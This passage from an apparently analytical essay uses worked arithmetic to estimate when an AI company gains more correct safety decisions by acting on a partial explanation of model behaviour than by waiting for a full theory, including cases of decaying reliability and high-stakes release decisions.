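
and p has to be above 0.58.

| What the company does | Sum | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the theory | 8 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.9 | 7.6 |
| Uses a partial explanation that is right 60% of the time, with no delay | 8 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.9 | 8.4 |
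| Does the same, with the theory two quarters late | 10 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9 | 7.8 |
| Uses one that is right 55% of the time, with the theory two quarters late | 10 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.9 | 7.3 |

More generally, let b be the success rate without an explanation, g the rate with the theory, m the number of quarters until the theory arrives and d the delay. The partial explanation pays if

p > (mb + dg)/(m + d)

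as long as the theory still arrives within the three years. The threshold is an average of b and g, weighted by m and d, so a short delay to a distant theory raises it only slightly.

If there is only an even chance that the theory ever arrives, the threshold with a two-quarter delay falls from 58% to about 54%. If the partial explanation helps theorists, as the early plots of the edge of stability did, there may be no delay. If the theory arrived one quarter early, the partial explanation would be worthwhile even if it were right only 45% of the time.

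A partial explanation can also become less reliable. Suppose it gives the right decision 80% of the time for four quarters, until new models arrive, and 40% of the time for the next six. With the theory two quarters late, the company gets 3.2 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 7.4 decisions right, fewer than if it had waited. If it notices the change and goes back to deciding without an explanation, it gets 3.2 + 3.0 + 1.8 = 8.0. Checking whether the explanation still works therefore adds 0.6 correct decisions, enough to make using the explanation better than waiting.

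Nobody knows any of these numbers for real companies. The easiest numbers to estimate are b and p, because a company could record which decisions relied on which explanation and how they turned out. However, it may never learn whether a model it held back would have been safe. A good proxy task gives a rough estimate of p for current models. The delay is harder to estimate because nobody can observe what the same researchers would have achieved by working on the theory instead. The only estimates of m and g are forecasts like Amodei's.

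The sums also give every decision equal weight. Suppose one decision, such as whether to release a particularly dangerous model, matters ten times as much as any other. If it comes in the tenth quarter, a company that waits will have the theory by then, but one that delayed it by two quarters won't, so the threshold for p rises to about 73%. If the decision comes in the third quarter, waiting can't help with it, and the threshold is only about 54%.
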